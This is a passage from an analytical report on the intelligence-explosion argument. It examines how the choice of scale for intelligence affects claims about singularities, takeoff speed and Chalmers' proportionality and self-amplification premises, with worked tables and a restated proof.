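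A change of scale can even affect whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down. In another of Ord's examples, a score with no singularity on either scale rises as t^10 on one and as 10 log t on the other. On the first scale, the score goes from 1 to 1,024 between years 1 and 2 and passes a million by year 4. On the second, using base-2 logarithms, it rises by 10 points between years 1 and 2, by 5.8 the following year and by 4.2 the year after that.

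Ord thinks A log A could describe real research if A and log A had different sources. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total because they learn a little from each other's work. Their combined progress is then proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form earlier, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

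Only a narrow range of equations gives this intermediate kind of growth. Multiplying A log A by log log A gives triply exponential growth, still without a singularity, but replacing log A by its square produces a singularity. Ord would consider the intermediate kind a minor curiosity if differential equations fully described research, but he takes it more seriously because real research doesn't proceed continuously.

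### The length of each cycle

An AI system has to be finished before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Designing better scaffolding (the software around a model) might take seconds, improving the main training run months, and designing new chipmaking machinery decades.

If cycles have a minimum length, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, even if the cycles get shorter. Only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to the score. With f(A) = A², for example, a continuous model gives hyperbolic growth, but a model with fixed cycles gives only doubly exponential growth. In models with fixed cycles, increasing returns normally produce super-exponential growth without an asymptote.

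Ord proves that this kind of model produces a singularity if and only if infinitely many cycles fit within a finite time and the score grows without bound. Cycles of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to one year. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two systems. The first multiplies its score by 2^A in every cycle, and its cycle lengths shrink as 1/n. Despite this rapid improvement, it never reaches a singularity. The second gains only 1/n points in its nth cycle, but it does reach a singularity because its cycle lengths shrink as 1/n^1.01.

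This result makes the choice of scale less important, because the first condition concerns only generation time, which a laboratory can measure in days without deciding how to score intelligence. If the second condition holds on one measure, it holds on all similar measures. Doubling time does depend on the scale. It equals the generation time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between successive scores, so squaring every score halves it.

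Li and colleagues also find that, in the models they study, any fixed delay before an improvement affects further research prevents a singularity. The score then grows doubly exponentially instead of reaching infinity in finite time. A singularity could still occur if the delay kept shrinking fast enough.

Ord doubts that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks they might fall until they reach a minimum, after which the score could grow exponentially at machine speed and finally level off near some upper limit. On a logarithmic scale, the score would follow a straight line, bend upwards into a steeper straight line, and then flatten. Changing the scale would change the names of the phases, but not the date on which the generation time stopped falling.

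### The unit in Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed of an intelligence explosion with a different equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. If a unit takes 10 researcher-years and 20 researchers are at work, intelligence rises by two units a year. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes the equation as true by definition. The substantive claims are therefore about how the two quantities will change, and recalcitrance depends on the unit chosen for intelligence.

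Suppose raising a score by one point on some scale always takes 10 researcher-years, so recalcitrance is constant. Raising the score from 1 to 10 then takes 90 researcher-years, and raising it from 10 to 100 takes 900. On the base-10 logarithmic scale, each of these improvements is one point, so recalcitrance rises tenfold from the first to the second.

If we square the scores instead, recalcitrance falls. Going from 10 to 11 adds 21 points on the squared scale, while going from 100 to 101 adds 201 for the same effort, so each point takes about a tenth as much effort at the higher level. In general, rescaling by g divides recalcitrance by g'(I). All three descriptions cover the same research and the same machines.

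Whether research has diminishing returns, in the sense that each further unit takes more effort, depends on the unit as well as on the research. Some fields have units that nobody wants to rescale. In drug development, for example, an approved drug counts as one drug in any decade. Thorstad reports that the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. To make a comparable claim about intelligence, we would first have to explain why a point near the top of the scale is worth the same as a point near the bottom.

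In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman considers a case where intelligence and optimization power have the same unit, and the AI eventually does nearly all the work of improving itself. Optimization power is then proportional to intelligence (I). If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², which leads to a singularity. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, growth is linear.

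Measuring intelligence and optimization power in the same unit means choosing a scale on which a system with twice the score does twice as much design work. On the logarithmic scale J = log I, optimization power is proportional to e^J. If recalcitrance is constant on the original scale, it is also proportional to e^J on the new one, so the two cancel and J rises at a constant rate. But if someone converts recalcitrance and then assumes that optimization power is proportional to J, progress appears to slow almost to a halt. This slowdown comes from the inconsistent conversion, since the machines still double their original score at regular intervals.

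Bostrom gives an example of a growth curve for an intelligence explosion. According to Thorstad, intelligence on this curve first doubles after 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months, with an asymptote at 18 months. On a square-root scale, the doubling becomes an increase by a factor of 1.4, and the thousandfold increase becomes a factor of 32. The timing doesn't change, since the same machine still appears after 7.5 months and the asymptote is still at 18. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, points out in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom offered these equations only as illustrations. He also said that the curve would break down as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not earlier.

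Bostrom's definitions of a slow, moderate and fast takeoff don't depend on the equation. A takeoff is slow if going from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. If both endpoints are fixed kinds of system, changing the intelligence scale doesn't change the classification. It also doesn't move Bostrom's "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, though identifying that point requires a way to compare the contributions of people and machines.

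### What a finite record can show

Claims about asymptotes concern a whole curve, up to infinity, but any record of AI progress ends today. Suppose the best system has improved steadily in rank for ten years. If we score each level of ability by the number of years it took to reach, progress is linear. If we use e raised to that number, it is exponential. If we use 1 divided by the years remaining until some later date T, it is hyperbolic, with an asymptote at whatever T we chose. Without a reason to prefer one of these scales, we can't determine from the record which kind of growth took place.

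Fixing the scale helps but does not settle whether growth will be singular. Ord's blow-up test depends on f(A) at every score up to infinity, and slow growth over one stretch can be followed by much faster growth later, or fast growth by much slower growth. He would count a returns exponent above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also suggests checking whether the exponent is changing and how much further the generation time could fall.

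The dates of improvements give some evidence about acceleration that doesn't depend on the scale. Li and colleagues ask how soon an observer could distinguish a constant flow of improvements from an accelerating one using only the waiting times between them. Suppose each improvement raises A by 10% and the exponent is 1.39. The arrival rate then rises by about 3.8% after each improvement, and by their approximate formula the observer needs about 29 improvements to tell the difference at a 5% error level. Squaring the scores turns each 10% gain into a 21% gain and lowers the exponent to 1.195, but the arrival rate still rises by about 3.8% each time.

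The observer in Li and colleagues' test knows the starting rate and sees every improvement when it happens, which real observers don't. Li and colleagues also treat what counts as one improvement as a modelling choice. Combining several small advances into one would change the waiting times, so the test still depends on how advances are counted, even though it doesn't require deciding how many points each one is worth.

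Comparing two histories also gives a measure of speed that doesn't depend on a scale. Ord imagines that human researchers alone would have produced the trajectory A(t), while AI assistance produces A(10t), so ten years of human-only progress take one year. Rescaling turns the two trajectories into g(A(t)) and g(A(10t)), and the factor of ten remains. The comparison does require a credible estimate of when people would have built each system without AI assistance. Ord warns that such a speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changed.

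The table groups the claims by which rescalings leave them true. Changing the unit multiplies every score by the same positive number, and changing the zero point adds the same number to every score.

| Claim | Rescalings that leave it true |
|---|---|
| A system with a named capability arrives in a given year | All |
| A fixed kind of superintelligence follows human-level AI within months | All |
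| Each system arrives in a tenth of the time that people alone would need | All |
| Each development cycle is shorter than the last | All |
| Growth is singular | Those between similar measures, including powers and logarithms |
| Growth is super-exponential | Changes of unit or zero, and powers, but not logarithms |
| Growth is exponential | Changes of unit, and powers, but not logarithms |
| The returns exponent is 1.5 | Changes of unit only |
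| The score doubles every four months | Changes of unit only |
| The score gains more points each year than the year before | Changes of unit or zero |
| Returns are diminishing, so each further point takes more effort | Changes of unit or zero |

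## Does tying the measure to the ordinary notion of intelligence answer the objection?

Chalmers responds to the relabelling objection by restricting the argument to measures that agree closely enough with intuitive measures of intelligence. On these measures, the conclusion still means that there will be AI far more intelligent than humans in the intuitive sense. A logarithmic or bounded scale on which the argument fails is then harmless, provided it departs far enough from the ordinary notion. A scale that turns the first AI+ into a superintelligence by exaggerating a small lead is also harmless.

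Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. A machine that designs a working vaccine scores the same whether or not it understands biology. Chalmers disagrees with the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who had argued that a computer emulation of a human brain might still lack a mind or intelligence, but this measure lets him set the dispute aside. He thinks the conclusion remains interesting on this measure, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not truly intelligent or conscious.

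The restriction and the stipulation together make up the functionalist reply that a measure counts as a measure of intelligence only if it fits what people ordinarily take intelligence to be and to do. Functionalists in philosophy define a thing by its role, as we define a clock as something that tells the time, whatever its parts. Chalmers doesn't use the word "functionalist" in either passage, and later writers do not seem to have adopted it as a name for this reply.

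In his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers does use "functionalist", but for the view that the right organisation can make a system conscious whether it consists of neurons or silicon. Opponents of this view think that consciousness depends on biology. Someone who believes that no computer will ever be conscious can still rank computers by what they achieve. The functionalism in the stipulation is also based only on outputs, whereas Chalmers' own case for machine minds concerns systems that also duplicate our internal computational structure.

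The stipulation alone doesn't exclude any rescaling. If a score depends only on a system's outputs, so do its logarithm and its square. Any reason for preferring one of these measures over the others has to come from the ordinary notion of intelligence.

### Dennett, Bringsjord and Davis

In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote mainly about consciousness, but he also objected to the idea of a measure of intelligence. As Chalmers summarises the objection, any measure humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answers that an anthropocentric measure still captures something humans care about, so an explosion by that measure would matter enormously. He adds that the argument may also work with a less anthropocentric measure.

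This is a fair answer to Dennett, but caring about a quantity doesn't determine which scale to use for it. People at a concert care how loud it is. If one concert is 20 decibels louder than another, its sound is 100 times as intense, and listeners may reasonably disagree about which number better describes the difference.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that AI can never reach AI++. Ordinary computers belong to one class of machines, and hypothetical machines that can solve problems no ordinary computer can solve belong to a higher one. Bringsjord claimed that a machine in the lower class can never create one in the higher class. Chalmers replies that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class alone. If humans are in the lower class, then Einstein is in the same class as ordinary people, apes and mice, and nothing in Bringsjord's argument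 shows that any human is near the top of it. Chalmers thinks Bringsjord's conception of intelligence is too far from the ordinary notion to bear on the argument for an intelligence explosion.

The functionalist reply clearly succeeds against a measure that puts Einstein level with a mouse. But Chalmers can reject that measure because it gets the order wrong, without any view about how far apart the two are in intelligence. A logarithmic scale is much harder to reject because it keeps the order.

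Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a related objection to *Superintelligence*, complaining that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value and assumes that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. MIRI answers that Bostrom cares about intelligence because it can solve practical problems and shape the future, so we should be concerned mainly with how powerful machines are. On this view, "intelligence" is a convenient name for the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or on particular surroundings. MIRI adds that if the word names a kind of power, it is trivially true that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power.

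Defining intelligence by practical power can conflict with Chalmers' version of the reply over speed. Davis had said that running faster only saves time. MIRI responds that AI scientists who think a million times faster than human ones could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. By the measure of practical power, they are far ahead of their human colleagues. But Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, so on his terms the two groups are equally intelligent. The two approaches therefore rank systems differently, and rescaling can't reconcile them because it leaves equal scores equal.

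Hutter doubts there is a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think before each move and should make better decisions. But if two programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, it is unclear whether the faster one is more intelligent. Chalmers agrees that the boundary is hard to draw. He suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms as well as we can, then stipulating which of them count as gains in intelligence. This is reasonable, but we need to stipulate only because the ordinary notion of intelligence doesn't settle the matter.

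### Does intuition fix distances as well as order?

Hutter distinguishes "true" intelligence, meaning what we would intuitively regard as intelligence, from "numerical" intelligence, meaning a score such as an IQ. In his chess example, changing the formula makes the programs' numerical intelligence go to infinity, but probably not their true intelligence. The functionalist reply relies on this contrast. But both of Hutter's scales rank the chess programs in the same order, so to use the contrast against a rescaling, we need to know more about true intelligence than which system has more of it.

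People can often agree on how to rank creatures by intelligence. Hutter notes that dogs are more intelligent than worms, and humans more intelligent than dogs, even if nobody can say exactly why. We can infer a few things about distance from such a ranking. For example, a human's lead over a mouse is greater than their lead over a dog, because dogs rank between mice and humans. But we can't use the ranking alone to compare adjacent gaps, such as the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person and the gap between that person and Einstein.

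Most people would probably say that the gap in intelligence between a mouse and an ordinary person is larger than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. To see how much this judgement rules out, suppose a measure gives the mouse 1, the ordinary person 80 and Einstein 100.

| Scale | Mouse to ordinary person | Ordinary person to Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 79 | 20 |
| Square of the score | 6,399 | 3,600 |
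| Fourth power of the score | 41 million | 59 million |
| Base-10 logarithm of the score | 1.90 | 0.10 |

The judgement that Einstein and the rest of us are close together, compared with a mouse, rules out the fourth power, which makes Einstein's lead over us larger than our lead over the mouse. It allows the square and the logarithm. The logarithm exaggerates the contrast, making our lead over the mouse about 20 times Einstein's lead over us. Someone who holds this judgement strongly therefore has no reason to reject the kind of scale on which Chalmers expects his argument to fail.

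If people could reliably say which of any two gaps in intelligence is larger, they could construct an interval scale. They could give a mouse 0 and an ordinary person 100, and a system exactly halfway between them would score 50. Repeatedly halving the gaps would fix the scores in between, and adding equal gaps above the person would extend the scale upwards. But people probably have no settled opinion on whether a crow, a pig or a chimpanzee is halfway between a mouse and a person.

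Ratios also require a zero, and a stone is a natural choice because it seems to have no intelligence. But squaring the scores changes the ratios while leaving the stone at zero, so a zero is useful only once the distances between scores are settled.

People also disagree about the distances that matter most for the argument. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers calls the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human relatively small. Thorstad replies that Turing's designs could equally be evidence that his ability far exceeded that of an average contemporary. He also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed such systems nearly as well. If so, the ordinary notion of intelligence doesn't even rank people in order of design ability, which is what the thesis is about.

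MIRI makes its own claim about distances in its reply to Davis, who had pointed out that an elephant's larger brain doesn't make it superintelligent compared with a mouse, and that we don't know enough about what separates Einstein from a village idiot to judge how easily a machine could go further. MIRI responds that some routes to superintelligence look orders of magnitude larger than either gap. But nobody has measured the difference between Einstein and a village idiot in units that could be compared with a millionfold increase in speed.

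### Above the human level

People form their judgements about intelligence by dealing with animals and other people, and AI++ would be far outside that range. MIRI quotes an example from Bostrom, who imagines we establish that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, since a collection of specialised programs for answering test questions could get the same score. Modern IQ tests also convert a person's standing among other people into a score, with 15 points to a standard deviation, so 6,455 is about 424 standard deviations above the average, a standing that no one in any human population has.

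The ordinary notion also relies on the fact that human abilities tend to go together, so evidence that we could reasonably rely on for a person can mislead us about a machine. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, an AI's excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming that it has broad abilities. Conversely, even the most capable systems may fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and such errors alone do not show that they lack outstanding general intelligence.

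Hutter considers a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. People outside would soon be unable to follow what it was doing. Information compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, so a society growing more intelligent might look more and more like noise from outside. If we gave credit only for outputs we could recognise as intelligent, its score could fall while its intelligence rose. Chalmers thinks outsiders are more likely to notice something, because even an explosion confined to computers would probably have effects elsewhere.

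We may be able to recognise a superintelligence by such effects without having a scale. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but that certain achievements would lead him to say an AI had reached it. This gives AI++ a meaning that no rescaling can change, but it doesn't provide a measure. We could know which achievements would convince us without knowing how close a machine is to them, or whether its latest improvement was as large as the one before.

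### Does the choice of measure beg the question?

Chalmers selects measures by what his conclusion would mean on them, not by whether his argument succeeds on them. His premises could still be false on every measure he admits, so the restriction does not make his argument circular. It would be circular to defend the premises by numbering the machines in a chain 1, 2, 3 and so on, because that makes every step equal by definition.

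"Intuitive" could mean one thing in the premises and another in the conclusion. Chalmers finds the proportionality thesis plausible "at least given an intuitive intelligence measure". If he means design ability by that, he needs to use the same measure when he concludes that the resulting machines will be far more intelligent than humans.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom switches notions in this way. It distinguishes three notions of intelligence: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a single quantity of general cognitive effectiveness, and skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI because building AI is a human cognitive task. He then argues that its intelligence would grow exponentially, which treats intelligence as a single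 quantity. But a mixture of many abilities may have no single value to put into a growth equation, and a system that scores high on the single quantity may be useless at designing AI. A commenter replies that an AI could improve several abilities at once, so the argument may not need a single quantity.

A simplified example shows how such a switch could lead to a false conclusion. Suppose design ability and practical power both have agreed units, each machine has ten times its maker's design ability, and power is the base-10 logarithm of design ability.

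| Generation | Design ability | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 |

If intelligence means design ability, it rises a thousandfold in three steps, as the proportionality thesis predicts. But the fourth machine has only four times the power of the first, so its high score is much less alarming than it looks. If intelligence means power, a high score would obviously matter, but the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%, and the thesis fails if "proportionate" refers to percentages. It would be a mistake to combine the thousandfold growth in design ability with the importance of high scores for power.

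A familiar meaning doesn't make the proportionality thesis true, either. Chalmers recalls a teacher in a Berkeley audience who applied Good's reasoning to teaching. A superteacher would surpass all existing teachers, and teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "teaching explosion" would follow. Most people have a reasonable idea of what a good teacher is, but, as Chalmers says, a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The same thesis about AI needs its own evidence, however well we understand the word "intelligence".

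### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

Thorstad challenges defenders of the singularity hypothesis to say which notion of intelligence they are using. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. Anyone who makes such a claim must identify a notion of intelligence on which it is true. They must then explain why intelligence in this sense supports their argument, and in particular why increases in it should bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent agents, and why agents several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human should have "impressive and godlike powers".

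People who find the figure absurd must have some intuitions about ratios of intelligence, but these intuitions don't obviously help Chalmers. Suppose instead that intelligence equals the base-10 logarithm of the transistor count. It then rises from 3.5 to 11.1 over the same period, making computers about three times as intelligent, which many people would find easier to believe. But because the transistor count doubled about every two years, the first doubling of intelligence on this scale would take about 24 years and the next about 47. Exponential progress in hardware therefore produces no explosion on the more believable scale. As Thorstad points out, if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing capacity, then capacity must grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

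The 33-million figure is a problem mainly for people who infer intelligence from hardware. Chalmers considers software the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI and thinks that extrapolating hardware trends is a poor guide. In a hostile review of one of his talks, a blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) accused him of making such an extrapolation, though Chalmers denied having used the word. The reviewer argued that computers already had far more computing power and speed than the human mind but were still nowhere near intelligent. Chalmers can accept that computing power isn't intelligence, and his argument doesn't require computers to have become 33 million times more intelligent. He still has to say which measure he would use and why what it measures would have the effects he expects.

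He could reply that an imprecise notion is good enough for an imprecise forecast. MIRI imagines a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise at an accelerating rate. Knowledge is too coarse a category for precise predictions, but the merchant would have had a better idea of the future than someone who expected nothing to change. This is a good defence of the merchant's prediction that people would come to know far more. His claim that the rise would accelerate is less secure, because it requires comparing how much knowledge people gained in different periods.

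A better answer is to accept that the ordinary notion allows many measures and to claim only what holds on all of them. Suppose AI++ means 100 times the human score, and the ordinary notion allows a certain measure, its square and its square root. Converted to the first measure, the three thresholds are 100, 10 and 10,000 times the human score. The table shows how many generations a chain starting at the human level needs to reach each threshold.

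| Gain per generation on the original scale | Squared scale | Original scale | Square-root scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 49 | 97 |
| 3% | 78 | 156 | 312 |

If each machine scores 10% more than its maker, the chain reaches AI++ within 100 generations on all three measures, so we needn't decide which is right. If the gain is 3%, whether it does so depends on the measure. If we also allow the logarithm, the result depends on the measure even at 10%, because the chain can then need thousands of generations. Chalmers therefore needs a reason to exclude the logarithm, and the intuitions about mice and Einstein don't justify excluding it.

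A more specific role for intelligence might supply the reason, if that role has its own units. One candidate is the amount of human work a system can do in a given time. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what took the Manhattan Project five years. In five years, it could complete about 158 million such projects. This number counts projects, so its ratios have a plain meaning that they would lose if we took logarithms.

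Such a measure would meet Thorstad's demand for a definite notion, but it would include speed, which Chalmers excludes from intelligence, and it would depend on which work we choose to count. It also would not guarantee an explosion. Someone would still have to show that a system able to do ten times as much human work can design a successor that does ten times as much again.

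## Can the argument be stated without a measure of intelligence?

A count of completed projects measures one specific ability, and Chalmers thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only specific abilities. He restates the argument in those terms in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", for people who doubt that intelligence is one thing. Many researchers believe in general intelligence, or *g*, which they think underlies people's performance on very different mental tasks, but Chalmers also cites Shalizi's view that *g* is a statistical artefact. Other doubters accept *g* for humans but not for machines, or suspect that abilities that go together in people may not go together in AI systems.

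The relabelling objection is separate from these doubts. Even a specific ability such as programming needs a scale before anyone can say how much it has grown. The restatement could therefore satisfy people who don't believe in general intelligence and still be open to that objection.

### Two abilities in place of intelligence

Chalmers restates the argument using two cognitive capacities, by which he means specific abilities that we can compare between systems. The first, G, is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. The second, H, is an ability we care about that rises when G rises far enough. If we can also create systems with more G than we have, then, absent defeaters, both G and H will explode.

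In the original argument, G and H are both intelligence. Chalmers suggests that G might instead be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability. He thinks it is reasonable to expect that we can create systems that program better than we do, and that these systems can create even better programmers. He also expects programming ability to correlate with various reasoning abilities.

This version avoids a confusion that the computer scientist Toby Walsh sees in arguments for a singularity. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh, quotes him as saying that such arguments confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. Walsh's example is a remark by Chalmers that if we produce an AI by machine learning, we will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. But "we" here refers to people extending their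 own method, so Chalmers is not making a claim about what the AI can improve. In the restated argument, G is the ability to do the task, and G′ (read "G prime") is the separate ability to create systems with G. Walsh can still ask for evidence that G and G′ rise together.

Hutter writes that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a definition of intelligence. In Hutter's summary, something like intelligence exists, many capacities correlate with it, and these capacities might explode, so intelligence might too. Hutter mostly agrees but complains that this leaves open what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like. The last step of his summary goes further than the restated argument, which draws a conclusion about G and H but not about intelligence. Thorstad allows in a footnote that the case for a singularity may not need the concept of general intelligence. He objects to the growth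 assumptions, which the restated argument keeps.

### The proof

Chalmers makes the argument precise with a few definitions:

- A parameter is a rule that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system.
- A parameter measures a capacity if it gives one system a higher number than another exactly when the first system has more of that capacity.
- G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x is able to create. If the best programmer that a team can build scores 11, the team's G′ is 11, whatever the team itself scores.
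- G strictly tracks H if, for any two systems a and b with G(a) > G(b), the ratio H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b). A system with twice the G then has at least twice the H.
- G loosely tracks H if, for every number y, there is a number x such that every system with G above x has H above y. There must also be systems with G above x, since otherwise the condition would be empty.

Both kinds of tracking need to hold only within some class of systems. The proof uses the systems downstream from us, which are those that can be reached by a chain that starts with us, where each system creates the next and G rises at every step. G is self-amplifying relative to us if G′(us) > G(us) and G strictly tracks G′ in these downstream systems.

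The argument has two premises: (i) G is self-amplifying relative to us, and (ii) G loosely tracks H downstream from us. It concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be G++ and H++, meaning systems whose G and H far exceed human levels. The proof runs as follows:

1. Call us AI₀. Since G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀), we can create a system AI₁ that has more G than we do.
2. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
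3. AI₁ has δ times our G, so by strict tracking it has at least δ times our G′. In symbols, G′(AI₁) ≥ δG′(AI₀).
4. We were able to create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁). Combining this with line 3 gives G′(AI₁) ≥ δG(AI₁).
5. AI₁ can therefore create a system AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δG(AI₁).
6. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system, so G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿG(AI₀). Since δ is greater than 1, G eventually passes any number.
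7. By loose tracking, a high enough G guarantees any given value of H, so H eventually passes any number too.

Chalmers doesn't state line 4, but the proof depends on it. Line 3 compares AI₁ with us, so strict tracking must hold between a human research community and its first machine, as well as between one machine and the next.

If δ is 1.1, a 100-fold rise in G takes 49 generations, just as it did for intelligence. A 100-fold rise in H may take longer. In Chalmers's example, it requires a 1,000-fold rise in G, which takes 73 generations. The next table shows how much the number of generations needed for this rise in H depends on how H is related to G.

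| How H depends on G | Rise in G needed for a 100-fold rise in H | Generations at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to G | 100-fold | 49 |
| As the two-thirds power of G | 1,000-fold | 73 |
| As the square root of G | 10,000-fold | 97 |
| Starts at 1 and gains one point for each tenfold rise in G | 1 followed by 99 zeros | 2,392 |

G loosely tracks H in all four rows, so premise (ii) can be true even if H would take thousands of generations to rise 100-fold. The restated conclusion also lacks the original argument's "soon after". To get a date, we would need to know how long a generation lasts and how fast H rises with G.

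### The measure returns

Chalmers does not discuss whether relabelling can also defeat this version of the argument, so the calculations below are this report's own check. Suppose that every system can create another with exactly twice its G.

| System | G | G′ | Base-2 logarithm of G | Base-2 logarithm of G′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI₀ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| AI₁ | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| AI₂ | 8 | 16 | 3 | 4 |

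On the original scale, AI₁ has twice the G of AI₀ and twice the G′, so strict tracking holds. On the logarithmic scale, AI₁ still scores twice as high as AI₀, but its best design scores only 1.5 times as high as AI₀'s best design (3 versus 2). Strict tracking fails and premise (i) is false, even though the machines are the same and their scores rise without limit on both scales.

The same thing happens whenever G′ = cG for some c above 1. Taking logarithms turns multiplying by c into adding log c, and adding the same positive amount to two positive numbers brings their ratio closer to 1. Parameters have to be positive, so the logarithm qualifies as one as long as every system has a G above 1. Walsh's complaint about scales in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) therefore applies to programming ability as well as intelligence.

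Moving the zero point can also break the premise. If we subtract 1 from every score in the table, AI₀ and AI₁ score 1 and 3, and their best designs score 3 and 7. AI₁ now scores three times as high as AI₀, but its best design scores only 2.33 times as high as AI₀'s. Strict tracking still holds if we square every score or take square roots, because that raises both ratios to the same power. Premise (i) therefore requires a scale for G with a true zero. The original argument, which measures intelligence, did not require one as long as δ was a difference.

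Relabelling can also make the premise true when the gains are shrinking. Walsh warns that an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times while its total improvement stays bounded. Let I be programming ability on some scale, and suppose the nth system in a chain scores 2 − 2⁻ⁿ. The scores approach 2 without reaching it. The last row of the table relabels each score I as 1/(2 − I).

| Scale | AI₀ | AI₁ | AI₂ | AI₃ | AI₄ |
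|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |
| 1/(2 − I) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

On the first scale, AI₁ scores 1.5 times as high as AI₀, but its best design scores only 1.17 times as high as AI₀'s best design. On the second scale, each system scores twice as high as its maker, so premise (i) holds and the proof works. On that scale AI₇ scores 128 and counts as a 100-fold improvement on us, although its score on the first scale, 1.992, is less than double ours.

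The definition of a parameter partly guards against this by requiring a number for every cognitive system. If some possible programmer scores 3 on the original scale, the formula gives it −1, which is not allowed. No other formula would work either. Premise (i), like the minimum step δ in the original argument, can hold for an endless chain only if the chain eventually outranks every possible system in G.

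That is more than most people would want to claim, and Chalmers again limits the number of generations, this time to the number needed to reach G++. As before, the limit removes the protection. We can keep the formula 1/(2 − I) up to AI₇, which scores 128, and then add one point to the new score for each further point of I. The programmer who scored 3 now scores about 129. All systems are still in the right order, and each of the first seven machines still scores twice as high as its maker.

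We can assign the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to any finite chain of systems in which each outranks its maker. If the best design improves smoothly with the designer's ability, we can also score the systems in between so that every designer's best design scores exactly twice as high as the designer. If we consider only how systems rank, then, the weakened premise (i) amounts to little more than the claim that each system can create a better one.

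Chalmers' definition allows all this because a parameter only has to get the order right to measure a capacity. He adds that we might also require degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". The restated argument depends on this requirement. Without it, the logarithm of G measures programming ability just as well as G does, and premise (i) is true on one measure and false on the other. The requirement would let us reject one of these measures, but only if programming ability comes in degrees that a scale could get right or wrong.

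The intuitive sense leads back to the functionalist reply and its difficulties with distances. The formal sense is more promising, because a specific ability may come with something to count. A system that writes 20 standard programs a day writes twice as many as one that writes 10, and a system that writes none scores zero. This gives programming ability an advantage over intelligence. But we could also measure programming ability by the length of the longest program a system can write without a mistake. If one count rises tenfold while the other doubles, strict tracking may hold for only one of them, and we would have to explain which count matters for designing AI.

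H can be relabelled as well, though it is harder to make premise (ii) false this way. If H eventually passes every number, its logarithm and square root do too, so loose tracking still holds. Loose tracking fails on a scale with a maximum. For example, if H is the percentage of reasoning problems a system solves, no amount of G will raise it above 100. H++ also means an H that "far exceeds" human levels, and an ordering alone doesn't determine what counts as far.

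We can avoid the scale for H, as we can for AI++, by naming an achievement, such as designing a working vaccine in a day. Premise (ii) then requires only that every system with enough G can do this. Naming an achievement does not help with premise (i), because strict tracking is a claim about ratios.

### When G explodes and nothing else does

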